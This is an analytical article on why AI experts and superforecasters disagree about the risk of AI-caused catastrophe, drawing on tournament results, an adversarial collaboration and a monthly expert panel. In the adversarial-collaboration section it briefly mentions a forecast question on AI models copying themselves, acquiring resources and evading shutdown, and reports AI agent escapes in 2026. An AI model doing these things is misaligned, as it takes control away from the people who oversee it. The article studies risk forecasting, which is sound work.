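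The pattern in the forecasts could also arise without bias. Someone who expects dangerous AI to arrive in the 2050s would give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. A person can also overestimate how much others worry and still be right about AI.

### What a forecasting record covers

Superforecasters' low estimates are attractive because superforecasters have records of accuracy and most of them have no career or company that depends on AI being dangerous or safe. A contributor to *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, an online discussion, argued that domain experts forecast badly and superforecasters much better, so everyone should revise their view of the risk.

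The forecasters' track record, however, comes from questions that resolve within about two years. Karger also told Rodriguez that most forecasting research concerns events whose true probability is between 20% and 80%. A long-run estimate of 0.38% is far outside both ranges.

It would be hard to check anyone's skill at forecasting such low probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.38% chance to each of a series of independent events whose true chance is 3%. The chance that at least one of *n* events happens is 1 − 0.97ⁿ, which reaches 95% only when *n* is about 100. Until the first one happened, she would score better than a colleague who correctly said 3%, because the lower forecast scores better when an event does not occur.

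Some forecasters with good records are also more worried. Another contributor to the same discussion cited Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an excellent record, which published much higher estimates of AI risk in September 2022. A reader of the institute's announcement noticed that several top performers in a separate forecasting contest also gave higher estimates than the average superforecaster, but he conceded that the sample was tiny and that he might have noticed only the cases that supported his view.

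In the tournament, participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. This would be further evidence for the low figures if the skill reflected good judgment about risk, but it may mostly reflect having typical opinions. If everyone assumes that others think as they do, the person nearest the middle of the group will predict the group best, even if the whole group puts the risk ten times too low.

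### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

Poor discussion may have been one reason for the stalemate. Participants wrote comments to near-strangers with anonymous usernames, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten the details. In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group of 11 domain experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. In this format, which psychologists call an adversarial collaboration, the two sides worked through their disagreement over the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

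Karger gives 25% and 0.1% as the two groups' starting estimates. The summary that the Forecasting Research Institute published with the finished report gives 20% and 0.12%. If the second pair are the final estimates, the ratio between the two groups' odds fell from about 330 to about 210. The participants had spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on the subject. The organisers judged that each side understood the other's arguments by the end, so they rejected poor engagement as the reason the groups still disagreed. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) describes the project as exploring the limits of this method.

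To test whether different expectations about the next few years explained the gap, the organisers also asked participants how much their estimates would change if particular events did or did not happen by 2030. The most informative question was expected to close only about one point of the 25-point gap.

One question shows why. Participants considered whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being shut down. The sceptics said that this would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, a tenfold increase, but they gave it only about a 1% chance of happening. If it didn't happen, their estimate would fall to about

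(0.1 − 0.01 × 1) ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.09%.

So a sceptic could expect her view to barely change by the end of the decade, yet still be open to persuasion by an event she thought very unlikely. The escapes by AI agents in the summer of 2026 involved some of the abilities in the question, and asking the same 11 sceptics again would show whether their views have changed.

Both groups expected powerful AI to arrive. Sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were also close. Sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction or another very bad outcome, such as the death of half of humanity together with a large fall in wellbeing. The groups' odds differed by a factor of 210 for the period to 2100, but only 1.6 for the thousand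 years.

Karger concludes that much of the disagreement is about when AI will become dangerous. If the sceptics' 30% risk over a thousand years were spread evenly, about 2.7% would fall before 2100, more than 20 times their estimate of 0.12%. Some of the difference arises because the thousand-year question covered a wider set of outcomes. To explain the rest, the sceptics would have to expect powerful AI to arrive this century but do little catastrophic harm for decades afterwards. They may expect this, since society could hand over control slowly. Alternatively, people asked about a thousand years may write down a round number without checking it against their other answers.

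### Which forecasts came true

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Four were about AI performance, three on standard benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and one on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

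| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level Olympiad performance by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The four results are far from independent, because the same advances in language models drove all of them. If they amount to a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts' picture of AI progress by about 3 to 1. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios between the columns would give about 65 to 1. Both figures concern the speed of progress, not whether fast progress leads to disaster.

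The experts' advantage didn't extend to clean energy, where both groups were too optimistic and experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Specialists may expect more change in their own fields than outsiders do, which proved correct for AI but not for hydrogen or carbon removal.

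The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen.

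That rule's success is relevant to the superforecasters' habits. People who practise on two-year questions repeatedly see that dramatic things don't happen, much as the students in the gambling experiments rarely saw the large loss. Learning to expect this makes their forecasts more accurate on most questions but less accurate on AI benchmarks. It may also have lowered their estimates of catastrophe, though nobody has tested this.

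The organisers had hoped that near-term accuracy would show whose long-term estimates to trust, but the correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. Neither sceptics nor worried experts can therefore claim that the better forecasters in the tournament tended to share their view. The test is weak, however, because the participants were all fairly skilled, so their accuracy varied little, and because a score based on 38 questions, many of them about things that stayed the same, depends a good deal on luck. The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

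### A panel that answers every month

The tournament's figures are four years old, and the institute has since started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people monthly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people in industry and policy, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports few differences between experts and superforecasters in the early rounds, though where they differed, experts tended to expect more AI progress. The median expert expected much less progress than the leaders of frontier AI companies do.

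Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel considered an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years, nearly the same event as in the tournament. The organisers had panellists assume either slow AI progress up to 2030, leaving AI a capable assistant, or rapid progress, producing AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median answers.

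| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute's article gives only the experts' medians for this question, so it doesn't show whether superforecasters still give much lower figures. It does give all three groups' medians for a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%.

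These answers don't fit the usual picture of a frightened public, worried experts and calm forecasters. Superforecasters thought serious harm slightly more likely than experts did, so a general confidence in technology can't explain their low estimates of extinction. The public, which tells pollsters it is anxious about AI, gave serious harm the lowest probability of the three groups. People can evidently be anxious about a technology without thinking a specific harm is likely, though those who had never thought about what counts as $100 billion of damage may also have settled on a number somewhat below the middle of the scale.

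### Bias or a different view of AI

The panel's two scenarios give a rough test of how much of the gap beliefs about AI progress can explain. Experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow, the same as superforecasters' estimate in 2022, and at 10% if it is rapid, close to AI experts' 12% in 2022. Their odds were 5.4 times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress, while AI experts' odds in 2022 were 6.7 times superforecasters'. Disagreement about speed could therefore explain most of the 2022 gap if superforecasters had been certain of slow progress and experts certain of rapid progress.

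They were nothing like that certain. Suppose superforecasters gave rapid progress a 20% chance and experts gave it 60%, with slow progress making up the rest. Their estimates would be

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6% and 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2% = 6.8%,

and their odds would differ by a factor of only about two. In the tournament, experts expected advanced AI in 2046 and superforecasters in 2060, which is also a modest difference. Definitions changed the superforecasters' answers a good deal. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, they gave only a 13% chance by 2070 to AI that can cheaply replace all human labour or transforms the world as profoundly.

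Much of the remaining gap is probably disagreement about how people will respond to powerful AI. In the tournament, those who worried less expected regulation or collective action to keep risky systems out of use, and thought it would be easier to make AI pursue human values. The 2026 panellists similarly disagreed about whether early accidents would lead governments to impose protections before an event could kill a tenth of humanity. The gap over economic growth also fits this explanation, since superforecasters accepted that AI would become very capable but thought the economy would absorb it gradually.

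Dread also does not easily explain the forecasts of economic growth. Fear of AI is no reason to expect output to rise by 15% in a year, yet the experts' and forecasters' odds differed by a factor of 11 to 16 on this question, more than on extinction. Excitement about AI's power could have inflated the experts' answers to both questions, but that is a different bias. Dread may still have raised the experts' estimates of extinction somewhat, but the forecasts leave little of the gap for it to explain.

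Familiarity with AI doesn't explain the gap either. If it made people calmer, AI experts should have given lower estimates than superforecasters, but they gave much higher ones. In Field's survey, respondents who knew more about the safety arguments were more worried, but the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent dozens of hours on those arguments and barely changed their estimates. There were only 11 of them, and the organisers had picked them for their scepticism, so people with less settled views might have responded differently.

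Affiliation has more support as an explanation for the gap. A commenter on the tournament's results quotes the report as saying that 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members have long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity. In AI Impacts' survey, people with a special interest in the subject were too few to move the median. In the tournament, if the 42% had all given the highest answers, the median of the remaining experts would be the answer at the 29th percentile of the whole group, which could easily be several times lower than the group's median. The experts were also more likely than the superforecasters to drop out (51% against 19%), and another commenter suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unconventional ideas.

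The movement's usual opinions don't match the experts' answers well, though. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* is one of the movement's standard works on the subject, put the existential risk over a century at about 10% for AI and 0.1% for nuclear war. The tournament's experts gave lower figures for AI extinction and a higher figure for nuclear extinction, although Ord's figures also include outcomes short of extinction. The later panel also found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, and people in industry and policy. One would expect such differences if employers or professional loyalties strongly shaped the answers.

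Superforecasters' reliance on base rates also involves judgment, because someone who wants a base rate for AI extinction has to choose which past events resemble it. Suppose she counts 50 technologies that people once feared would end humanity, none of which did. Laplace's rule of succession, a crude formula for events that have never happened, gives the next such technology a 1 ÷ (50 + 2) chance of ending humanity, or about 2%. Reaching the superforecasters' 0.38% would take about 260 harmless technologies. If she instead counts cases in which a more capable species spread into the territory of a less capable one, the figure will be far higher. She has to argue for one comparison over the other, and the same habits and loyalties that influence experts may influence her choice.

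Experts and superforecasters now disagree less about the speed of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. Both dates may be too late. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* suggests, based on recent benchmark results, that the median expert substantially underestimates progress. Because the two dates are so close, timing can no longer explain much of any remaining gap between the groups' estimates of catastrophe.
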